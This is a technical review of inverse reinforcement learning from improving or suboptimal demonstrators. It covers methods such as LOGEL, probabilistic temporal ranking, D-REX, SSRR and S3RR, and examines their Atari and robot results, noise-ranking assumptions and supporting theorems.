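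$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy changed in the next state $s'$. The recovered reward can differ from the true one by a term of the form $f(s) - \gamma \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

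In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer the learner's exact policies before and after a single update, which raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible, so one update was enough to recover the task.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from recorded states and actions. With 1,000 recorded steps per update and a wrong value for $\alpha$, the observer still beat three of four kinds of learner in the grid world, including one whose updates were random steps towards the best policy. It fell slightly short of the fourth, a Q-learning agent, with 3.65 against 3.99.

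Jacq and colleagues then watched PPO agents learn to control simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the first policy observed and 1 is the last, the observer reached 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.53 on Ant and 1.40 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the learner fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

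Unlike T-REX, this method needs the learner's actions. It also starts both the reward and the new policy from an imitation of the learner's last observed behaviour, so its good results don't come only from studying the improvements.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people don't improve steadily. Their method, LOGEL, assumes only that the learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that looks best under its reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can look for the weights $w$ that best explain the adjustments:

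$$\min_w \sum_t \left\lVert (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mu(\pi_{\theta_t})\, w \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ stands for the feature counts and $\eta_t$ for the size of the learner's step. A step that is too large can make performance worse, but its direction still carries information about the reward. A time-based ranking would simply label the worse attempt as better.

LOGEL found a good reward on Hopper, where the method of Jacq and colleagues failed again. But Ramponi and colleagues gave LOGEL two well-chosen features, the distance moved since the last step and the size of the action, while the other method had to learn its reward with a neural network. Hopper's task is mostly to move forward, so the features explain much of LOGEL's success.

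LOGEL can estimate both the learner's policies and its step sizes from the recordings. A later method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses recorded states and actions, but assumes that the learner's step size is small and known to the observer.

All of these methods need a fairly specific account of how the learner learns, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such account is necessary. Suppose an observer knows only that the learner's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. A learner who always picks the same action fits this description whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good. The observer can find out which action is best but not how much worse the others are. If the learner instead settles into choosing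 actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward, the observer can recover the differences in reward by counting choices. This requires the learner to keep making poor choices at a steady rate, which is a strong assumption to make about a person.

### Time order within one demonstration

*Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea that later is better within a single demonstration. The main example is an ultrasound scan, in which the operator moves a probe until the target comes into view. The final images are usually better than the early ones, even if the operator makes many wrong moves during the search.

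Probabilistic temporal ranking (PTR) draws two images from the same demonstration and labels the later one as better. It then fits a reward with T-REX's formula, but compares single compressed images instead of snippets. The model also gives similar images similar rewards. A blurred image that appears throughout the search is labelled better in some pairs and worse in others, so it gets a middling reward, while a clear view of the target appears mostly at the end and gets a high one. The learned reward can therefore dip during a demonstration, even though PTR always labels the later image as better.

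Burke and colleagues guided a robot arm by hand through ten searches for a lump of Blu Tack in a soft container of ultrasound gel. They drew 50,000 image pairs from these searches. The robot then searched for the lump by itself, choosing positions where the predicted reward was high or uncertain. Over 15 trials, its final images had an average rating of 0.254 with PTR and 0.119 with a maximum-entropy IRL reward, on a scale fitted to human comparisons. The robot found the lump consistently with PTR, but often missed it or captured only part of it with the maximum-entropy reward.

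Burke and colleagues also compared PTR with T-REX and D-REX in a grid world where the demonstrator had to search for a goal. With five demonstrations, agents trained on the PTR reward averaged a return of 7.42, against 0.42 for T-REX and 0.49 for D-REX. This is weak evidence of how T-REX would perform with a proper ranking, because they ranked its demonstrations by length, as a rough guide to quality. T-REX improved considerably with more demonstrations and a good mix of short and long searches. For the ultrasound images, they point out that length is a poor guide, since a long search can end in an excellent view and a short one in a passable view.

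PTR needs a task that builds towards a goal, and it fails if the demonstrations never reach that goal. It worked on swinging up a pendulum but not on the running robots, even with 100 demonstrations from a trained agent. On Hopper, the resulting policy had a return of 183, against the demonstrator's 3,437. A robot that already runs well does no better at step 900 than at step 100, so the time labels don't distinguish good running from bad. Ranking attempts by when they occurred in training did work on Hopper, because early attempts were worse than late ones. Reward models for robot video now use similar labels for progress within a task, where the same condition applies.

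Burke and colleagues also tried PTR on Breakout, using 20 unranked games from a trained agent, and the new agent learned to play reasonably well. They explain that in survival games like this, PTR rewards whatever appears on the screen after a long time in play. This makes it more plausible that the T-REX agent learned to play Beam Rider from the timing rule rather than from the workers' votes.

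## D-REX: producing the ranking by adding noise

Ranking attempts by time works only if the learner is improving. D-REX can start from unranked demonstrations that may all be about equally good, because it produces worse examples itself by adding random actions to a policy. If a policy trained to imitate a Breakout player moves the paddle at random half the time, it will almost certainly score lower than it would without the random moves, so D-REX can rank the two games without anyone watching them.

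### From one clone to a hundred ranked runs

Brown and colleagues set out the method in five steps:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability $\epsilon$.
3. For every two runs with different noise levels, label the run with less noise as better.
4. Fit a reward network to these labels with T-REX's pairwise loss.
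5. Train a new policy on the learned reward with PPO.

For each Atari game, D-REX cloned ten demonstrations and ran the clone 20 times at each of five noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). This gives 4,000 pairs of runs with different noise levels, compared with 66 for T-REX. D-REX then cut 40,000 pairs of snippets from these runs, using the same timing rule as T-REX. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, it cloned a single trajectory of 1,000 steps and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels. Here it left out pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made reward learning more stable.

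T-REX can learn its reward from recordings alone, but D-REX has to generate extra data by running the clone in the game or on the robot, including at noise levels where every action is random. This is risky on real hardware, though harmless in a simulator.

The network learns from what changes as the noise increases. In Breakout, noisier runs have fewer broken bricks and more missed balls, so training raises the predicted reward for broken bricks and lowers it for missed balls. Anything equally common at every noise level, such as the border of the screen, is neither rewarded nor penalized. But noise also disrupts the demonstrator's bad habits. If the demonstrator always waits in the left corner, the clone will do so less often as noise increases, so the network will reward waiting there as if it were part of the goal.

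D-REX as tested does not learn from observation alone, because behavioural cloning needs to know which action the demonstrator took in each state. The *D-REX Project Page* gives the example of a robot that downloads YouTube videos of a task without knowing which ones are good, but the published version of D-REX couldn't use such videos because they don't record actions. Brown and colleagues suggest in the D-REX paper that a method for imitation from observation could produce the initial clone instead. BCO, the method of this kind in the T-REX experiments, played some games so badly that adding noise would not have made its play worse, so on those games this approach would need a better way of inferring the actions.

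### How many mistakes the noise adds

To justify ranking runs by noise, Brown and colleagues count mistakes. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$ in every state. At noise level $\epsilon$, the clone's choice goes through with probability $1-\epsilon$. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best. The noisy clone therefore takes the best action with probability $\beta(1-\epsilon)$, and the probability of a mistake is

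$$p_\epsilon = 1 - \beta(1-\epsilon).$$

With $\beta = 0.6$ and a run of 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 400 without noise, 700 at a noise level of 0.5 and 1,000 at a noise level of 1. The number in a run has a standard deviation of about 15, so when two runs have clearly different noise levels, the noisier one will practically always have more mistakes.

The calculation assumes that each state has one best action, that the clone is equally likely to choose it in every state, and that the states in a run are independent. It also assumes a long run of fixed length. In a game with lives, a very noisy player may lose so early that it makes fewer total mistakes than a better player that keeps going.

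The assumption of many actions matters less. Breakout has four actions, so a random one is the best a quarter of the time. The exact formula is

$$p_\epsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For $\beta = 0.6$ it gives 400, 575 and 750 mistakes at the same three noise levels. The number rises with noise whenever $\beta$ is greater than $1/|A|$, which means that the clone only has to find the best action more often than random choice does.

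A more serious gap in the argument is that it counts only mistakes, while Brown and colleagues state their conclusion in terms of return. A player can make a hundred pointless movements harmlessly while the ball is far away, then lose a life with one badly timed movement. They do consider how early mistakes lead to later ones, using Ross and Bagnell's result that the noisy clone's return is at most $T^2 p_\epsilon$ below the optimal policy's over $T$ steps. This bound rises with noise, but the actual shortfall could stay well below it without rising. In the example, the bound is 400,000 even without noise, although a policy that can lose at most 1 point per step can't lose more than 1,000 in total.

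The better evidence comes from experiments in which Brown and colleagues measured the clone's return at each noise level on all nine of their tasks. As noise increased, average return fell almost steadily from near the demonstrator's average to the level of random play. Each average covers 20 runs on Atari or five on the robot tasks, so individual pairs of runs can still be in the wrong order.

Correctly ranked runs can also produce badly labelled snippets. Crowley and colleagues consider two very noisy games of capture-the-flag that the team loses. The timing rule allows D-REX to compare the end of the less noisy game, when the team is far behind, with the start of the noisier one, when the score is still level. D-REX then labels the losing position as better. Because the later snippet always gets the better label, they argue, the learned reward can't fall below its value at the start of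 a game, however badly the team is doing.

### Results on nine tasks

The demonstrations came from partly trained PPO agents. The D-REX scores are true returns from the best of three training runs, averaged over 20 trials. Brown and colleagues published worst scores only for the Atari games.

| Task | Worst demonstration | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX average | D-REX worst | Clone | GAIL |
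| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | – | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | – | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | – | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 900 | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 2,916 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 17 | 34.5 | 59.0 | 94.7 | 62 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 37 | 85.5 | 134.0 | 247.9 | 152 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | −5 | 3.7 | 14.0 | −9.5 | −21 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
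| Q\*bert | 575 | 770.0 | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 7,675 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 |
| Seaquest | 320 | 524.0 | 720.0 | 801.0 | 800 | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 190 | 538.5 | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 575 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On five Atari games, even its worst trial beat the best demonstration. (The Q\*bert score comes from the loophole involving the enemy Coily.)

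The most striking result was on HalfCheetah, where the clone had a negative return, far below that of the single demonstration it was trained to imitate. An agent trained on the reward learned from the clone's ranked noisy runs still got five times the demonstrator's return. D-REX can evidently work with a poor clone, as long as adding noise makes the clone worse.

The Hopper result is less convincing. D-REX's return had a standard deviation of 1,574.2, so its performance varied widely between trials. GAIL, an imitation method that uses no ranking, scored higher than D-REX, with more than twice the return of the best demonstration. Beating the demonstrator on Hopper is therefore not good evidence that the ranking helped.

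Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration for the Atari games other than Q\*bert. Pong lowers this average considerably because its fall from 14 to −9.5 counts as −168%, although percentages mean little for a score that can be negative. Without Pong, the average is 81%, and much of that comes from Beam Rider.

D-REX failed on Pong, however the result is calculated. The demonstrator and its clone both won on average, but the D-REX agent lost by 9.5 points on average and by 21 in its worst game. The learned reward was partly sensible, since it was lowest when the ball came back into play after the opponent had scored. But the attention map showed that it also depended on artefacts outside the playing field. The timing rule and the sigmoid favour long games in D-REX, as they do in T-REX, which may have contributed to the loss.

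The same timing rule may explain why the learned reward on Enduro was highest on a frame where the lighting changes as the car enters another section of the track. A change in lighting is a sign that the car has been driving for a while, and the rule makes the network more likely to reward such signs.

D-REX's scores can be compared only roughly with the earlier T-REX scores because the demonstrations were different. D-REX's best demonstration was better than T-REX's on all seven games. D-REX scored higher than T-REX on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders but lower on Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert. On Breakout, it reached less than half of T-REX's score. Demonstrations of real improvement may contain information about good play that a degraded clone can't provide.

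### A point for every step

D-REX uses the same sigmoid as T-REX on Atari, so Brown and colleagues tested whether the resulting survival bonus alone could explain the results. They trained PPO agents with the same setup but replaced the learned reward with +1 at every step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
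| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX did better on every game except Pong, and Brown and colleagues conclude that it learns more than a survival bonus. The clearest support is that D-REX learned to play Enduro and Seaquest. In both games, an agent can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing, so a survival bonus gives it no incentive to play.

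On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, an agent trained on the survival bonus outscored the best demonstration without using any demonstrations. D-REX scored 29%, 38% and 32% higher than that agent on these games, a much smaller margin than it had over the demonstrator. Beating the demonstrator is therefore a weak test of a learned reward in games where staying alive is most of the task.

The baseline also casts doubt on T-REX's success on Beam Rider. With either the true ranking or the Mechanical Turk labels, T-REX scored well below the 5,583.5 that the survival bonus achieved with the same algorithm and number of frames. Neither result is evidence that T-REX learned anything useful about the game beyond the value of staying alive.

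### Doing nothing as the worst demonstration

The survival problem also appeared in early versions of D-REX. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward function often gave the agent a small bonus for being alive, and that agents trained with PPO sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting this bonus indefinitely. To prevent this, they added four 500-step runs in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else, including completely random play.

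The pairwise loss still allows any constant to be added to the reward, but the extra runs lower the reward of screens on which nothing happens. Once the network's outputs for these screens are strongly negative, the sigmoid turns them into rewards close to zero, so the agent gains almost nothing by waiting.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the added runs encode some knowledge of the task. They note that inaction is usually worse than trying, but might be the best choice in very risky situations. A D-REX reward for such a task would teach the agent to act when it shouldn't. The fix also qualifies the claim that D-REX needs only unranked demonstrations, because someone had to notice what the agent was doing wrong and tell the learner it was bad.

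In Breakout, the clone can also get stuck doing nothing. The player has to press a button to release a new ball, and without noise the clone may keep waiting for one. D-REX therefore set its lowest noise level for Atari at 0.02 instead of zero.

### Why the middle return lands halfway

D-REX records exactly how much noise went into each run but uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information. They prove a theorem about three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the loss is lowest when

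$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2},$$

whatever the middle noise level is.

To see why, write the part of the loss that depends on $r_2$ in terms of the gaps between the returns:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_2 - r_3)}\right).$$

The two gaps add up to $r_1 - r_3$, so widening one narrows the other. As a gap widens, each further increase lowers the loss by less. If the gaps are unequal, moving $r_2$ to widen the smaller one therefore lowers that gap's loss more than it raises the other's, until the gaps are equal. With a total gap of 2, the total loss is 0.63 when both gaps are 1, and 0.75 when they are 0.2 and 1.8.

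The noise levels don't appear in this expression. Chen and colleagues point out that runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise therefore have the same ideal returns as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%. A clone with 1% noise plays almost as well as one without noise, so its return should be close to $r_1$, not halfway between $r_1$ and the return of random play.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes the learner can set the three returns freely. A reward network computes each return by adding up rewards for individual states. Runs with 0% and 1% noise pass through nearly the same states, so the network can't easily give them very different returns. Brown and colleagues' rule for the robots also prevents this example, because it drops pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. The 1% run would then be compared only with the random run, so the loss would not push its return towards the halfway point.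 The loss still ignores how far apart the remaining noise levels are.

### Fitting the noise curve

Chen and colleagues next measured how performance actually falls with noise. They trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, and ran them at different noise levels. A sigmoid curve fitted the results well:

$$\sigma(\epsilon) = \frac{c}{1 + \exp(-k(\epsilon - x_0))} + y_0.$$

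Here $c$ sets the curve's height, $y_0$ its vertical position, $x_0$ its midpoint and $k$ its steepness. Such a curve can stay almost flat at low noise, drop sharply and then level off near random play. The average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX.

Part of this advantage comes from the sigmoid's flexibility. It has four adjustable parameters, and the Atari curves had only five noise levels, so a close fit there is weak evidence. The MuJoCo curves, with 20 levels, are a better test. The agents were also fully trained, whereas D-REX adds noise to a clone of a poor demonstrator.

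Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), uses the fitted curve in place of the ranking. It first runs adversarial IRL (AIRL) on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores each noisy run with the rough reward, and fits the sigmoid to these scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network to make the total reward of each run match the curve at that run's noise level:

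$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s,a) - \sigma(\epsilon_\tau)\right)^2\right].$$

Under this loss, a run with 1% noise has nearly the same target as a run with no noise. But the targets are only as good as the rough reward, and AIRL fits its reward mainly to the behaviour of its own current policy, which is not very noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds up to 25% noise to some of the policy's runs during AIRL training so that the reward is also fitted to worse behaviour.

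They tested D-REX and SSRR on noisy runs from a behavioural clone (which the original D-REX used), AIRL and Noisy-AIRL. The table gives the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five sets of runs.

| Source of noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Clone | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
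| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of 0.797 for D-REX on Hopper, but that figure is for runs from AIRL. D-REX had no correlation on Hopper with runs from its usual clone.

SSRR did no better there with the same runs, so the problem was the clone, not the pairwise loss. With cloned runs, the two methods' correlations differed by less than 0.04 on all three robots. The source of the runs mattered more on Hopper, where switching to Noisy-AIRL raised D-REX's correlation to 0.880. Ant was the exception, with SSRR reaching 0.970 on Noisy-AIRL runs and D-REX only 0.199. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise may affect the clone on Ant in a way that better suits D-REX's loss. The midpoint theorem seems to explain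 only part of SSRR's advantage.

The Hopper in these tests was also harder to learn from than the usual version. Normally, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the true return depends almost entirely on how long the episode lasts. Chen and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 per step would then correlate nearly perfectly with the true reward. They switched off early endings for Hopper and Ant to rule out this shortcut. Brown and colleagues published baselines that reward survival only for the Atari games.

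Chen and colleagues then trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For each method, they used whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, which is only possible when the true reward is known. The results also don't show where D-REX's noisy runs came from here, and the source matters a great deal on Hopper.

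A test on a real robot arm used five demonstrations of a topspin shot in table tennis. The team could not send random speeds to the arm, so they degraded the movement by adding smooth random disturbances to each joint's speed. The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball's downward acceleration, which includes gravity as well as spin, was 14% higher. These averages cover only successful shots, which made up 75% of the policy's attempts. The test did not include D-REX.

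Crowley and colleagues built their method on D-REX rather than SSRR. They argue that a fixed curve shape could bias the learned returns, and that the AIRL stage is slow and tends to work poorly on complex inputs. Tucker and colleagues had already found AIRL very hard to use on Atari images. SSRR's reward learning has results only for the simulated robots and the table-tennis arm, so it doesn't yet replace D-REX for learning from screen images.

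### Other ways to make a policy worse

A year later, the same team questioned the use of random noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). They point out that noise does little damage when it falls on unimportant moments, such as while a robot is standing idle. They add that random behaviour is not the worst possible. A robot cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards does worse, and adding noise to a forward-running policy won't show the learner any backward running.

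Their method, S3RR, keeps SSRR's curve but trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of quality. They tried three ways of making these policies worse: giving AIRL fewer demonstrations, using smaller networks, and penalising large network weights more heavily. The table gives the correlation with true returns and, in brackets, the return of a policy trained on the reward.

| Way of degrading the policy | HalfCheetah | Ant |
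| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 (573) | 0.941 (956) |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 (4,968) | 0.816 (944) |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 (8,022) | 0.741 (952) |
| Random noise (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 (2,853) | 0.970 (3,944) |

The best demonstrations had returns of 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. The weight penalty worked very well on HalfCheetah, but on Ant all three alternatives did worse than the demonstrator. The paper calls the HalfCheetah policy 415% better than SSRR's, but 415 is the difference in percentage points between 644% and 229% of the best demonstration's return. The policy's return was 2.8 times SSRR's. This comparison is also imprecise, because the SSRR returns are the same as in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations.

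The weight penalty also shows that a plausible way of degrading a policy can give the wrong order. In discussing the poor correlation on Ant, Chen and colleagues report that AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. A ranking by penalty would therefore put the random policy above a good one, whereas adding enough random noise to a policy reliably makes it act randomly.

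High correlation did not guarantee a good policy either. On HalfCheetah, using fewer demonstrations gave almost the same correlation as SSRR (0.936 against 0.941), but the resulting policy had a fifth of SSRR's return. The correlation is measured on trajectories that the researchers collected, and a policy in training can find others.

*PROF* (2025) uses noise to choose between candidate reward functions that a language model has written as code. It adds noise to an expert trajectory and favours candidates that give the original a higher return than the noisy versions and the other trajectories in the dataset. This requires noise to make the expert trajectory worse, but it doesn't require a graded order in which more noise is always worse. *PROF* leaves the final step of each trajectory unchanged, because noise there could make a failure look like a success or the reverse.

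### Demonstrators of unequal skill

D-REX trains one clone on all the demonstrations, so it doesn't use any differences in quality between them. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Imitating the Imperfect* that it treats the demonstrators as equally skilled and then creates artificial differences with noise. They also doubt that performance always falls steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. Their last objection, which applies equally to T-REX, is that the reward stays fixed while the agent trains, so it may be wrong in states that the demonstrations never reached.

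Their alternative, LEOS-IL, starts from recordings that show which demonstrator produced each action. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator from the state and action. If one demonstrator acts well more often than another, these predictions contain information about which actions are good, and LEOS-IL uses them to estimate each demonstrator's skill and score individual actions. An agent then trains on the scores, while LEOS-IL keeps updating them with the agent's own behaviour. An expert must also check at least one action, because the data alone don't determine which of the two groups of actions is the good one.

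Pan and colleagues did not include D-REX in their experiments, so they have no comparative result to support their objections. Their tests also pose a different problem from the one D-REX is meant for, in which the data contain no expert behaviour. They built each demonstrator's data by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from a poor one, and even in the hardest test 5% to 15% of the actions came from the fully trained policy. LEOS-IL is good at finding this expert behaviour. When the demonstrators varied widely in skill, it reached a return of 6,085 on Ant, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method that learned from the same mixed data. The fully trained policy's return on Ant was 6,766, and LEOS-IL did not exceed that policy's return on any of the four robots.

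## Why a ranking can say more than a demonstration

Brown and colleagues give a short theory of why D-REX should work. They prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator, argue that a ranking narrows down the reward further than expert behaviour does, and estimate how many comparisons this takes. The first two results hold up with some qualifications, but the estimate is far too optimistic.

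### When beating the demonstrator is certain

Theorem 1 concerns a learned reward of the form $\hat R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Let $e$ be the largest difference between the learned and the true reward in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the learner ends up with. Then $\hat\pi$ has a higher expected return than the demonstrations' average, $J(\mathcal{D})$, if

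$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \lVert \mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi) \rVert_\infty + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum, measured in true reward. The first term on the right is the largest difference between the two policies in any one feature count. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the second term is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the demonstrator must fall short by more than a fifth of that for the theorem to apply.

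The feature-count term can make the condition fail even when the learned policy performs well. Brown and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to keep the term small once the learned reward is right. But a robot that passes an obstacle on the left may earn exactly as much reward as one that passes it on the right and still have a very different feature count.

This term is unnecessary if $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward. Write $J(\pi \mid R)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under the reward $R$. Then

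$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^* \mid R^*) &\le J(\pi^* \mid \hat R) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \\
&\le J(\hat\pi \mid \hat R) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \\
&\le J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines hold because changing every reward by at most $e$ changes a return by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second holds because no policy has a higher return than $\hat\pi$ under $\hat R$. So the learner's return is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum, and the learner outperforms any demonstrator whose return is further below it. If PPO finds a policy that isn't quite optimal for $\hat R$, that policy's shortfall in return under $\hat R$ replaces the feature-count term.

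The remaining term can't shrink further in general. Suppose an agent can stay forever in a room worth 0.6 per step or in one worth 0.4, and the learned reward is 0.5 for both, so the largest error is 0.1. An agent that settles in the wrong room gets 40 instead of 60, a loss of exactly 20.

Rescaling the learned reward doesn't change its best policy, and neither does adding a constant if episodes never end early. The condition is therefore milder than it looks, because $e$ only has to be small for the most favourable choice of scale and constant. The same argument shows that the learner beats even the best demonstration if that demonstration falls short of the optimum by more than the bound.

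However, $e$ is the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached, so a low training loss doesn't limit it. The condition also gets easier to meet as the demonstrator gets worse, although a worse demonstrator presumably gives the learner less information and so makes $e$ larger. Brown and colleagues don't estimate $e$ for any of their nine tasks. Their theorem explains how a learner can outperform its demonstrator, but it doesn't predict that D-REX will succeed on Breakout and fail on Pong.

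### What an expert's behaviour hides

If the goal is a small reward error, the next question is whether a ranking reduces the error more than expert behaviour does. Proposition 1 in the D-REX theory comes from Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. They wrote the paper in 2011, but it was rejected, and they left it unpublished until Daniel Brown asked Castro how to cite it.

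The proof uses a task with one step and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, which lead to different states with rewards of 1, −100 and 0, respectively. An expert always chooses *a*. A learner trained only on this choice can fit it with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, which make *a* the best action but rate *b* and *c* equally. If the learner is also given the ranking of *a* over *c* and *c* over *b*, it has to assign *b* the lowest reward.

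The extra knowledge makes no difference while the environment stays the same, because the agent picks *a* under either reward. It matters when the learned reward is used in a different environment. Brown and colleagues suppose that *a* starts leading to the state that only *b* used to reach. The learner without a ranking is then indifferent between all three actions and may well incur the loss of 100, while the learner with the ranking chooses *c*. The learner still can't infer the size of the loss from the ranking, since rewards of 1, −0.001 and 0 would have the same order.

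Castro and colleagues also tried a larger example, a 16 by 16 grid in which even rows are better than odd ones but the optimal policy doesn't show this. Their method looked for reward weights that separate four ranks of policy as widely as possible, and it learned to prefer the even rows. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used only the expert's behaviour, didn't learn this preference, and its policies performed at least 20% worse relative to the optimum. The ranked method had three more kinds of behaviour to learn from, though.

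Proposition 2 makes the argument general. With a linear reward, a policy's return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_2$, then

$$w \cdot \left(\mu(\pi_1) - \mu(\pi_2)\right) \ge 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Knowing the best policy gives one such inequality for each alternative to it. A complete ranking gives all of those inequalities and also the ones between the alternatives, so the set of weights that satisfies the ranking can't be larger than the set left by knowing only the best policy.

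In the earlier example, the three walking attempts had progress and fall counts of (2, 3) for A, (4, 2) for B and (5, 1) for C, the best. If these are the only possible behaviours, knowing that C is best leaves 46.9% of all directions for the two weights possible. Adding that B is better than A reduces this to 44.9%, so Proposition 2 holds but the ranking hardly helps here.

The ranking helps far more when the best attempt isn't optimal, which is the situation T-REX and D-REX are designed for. Suppose the robot could also have managed 9 units of progress without falling. A learner that treats C as optimal must assign C at least as much reward as this better attempt, so $w_2 \ge 4w_1$. Since C is also better than B, $w_1 \ge w_2$. Both inequalities can hold only if $w_1$ is zero or negative, which would make progress worthless or harmful. Learning from a ranking avoids this error because it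 doesn't require the false assumption that C is the best the robot can do.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including Daniel Brown, strengthen Proposition 2 by showing that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of weights than unlimited optimal demonstrations. This result requires a task with some variety. If only two trajectories are possible, a demonstration of the better one already contains the only possible comparison.

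When data is scarce, demonstrations can be more informative than comparisons. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward weights more than comparisons did. An optimal demonstration implies that its trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start, while a comparison gives only one constraint on the weights. This advantage also depends on the demonstrator being optimal.

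### How many comparisons it takes

Corollary 1 puts a number on the benefit. Brown and colleagues derive that $k$ random preferences leave $1/2^k$ of the wrong rewards, so that removing $x$% of them takes

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

preferences. Seven would be enough to remove 99%.

Any cut through the origin removes half of all directions. The derivation assumes that each later cut also removes half of what is left, but the first cuts tend to remove rewards that are very different from the true one, since most comparisons rule those out. The remaining rewards are similar to the true one and order most pairs the same way, so they are much harder to eliminate.

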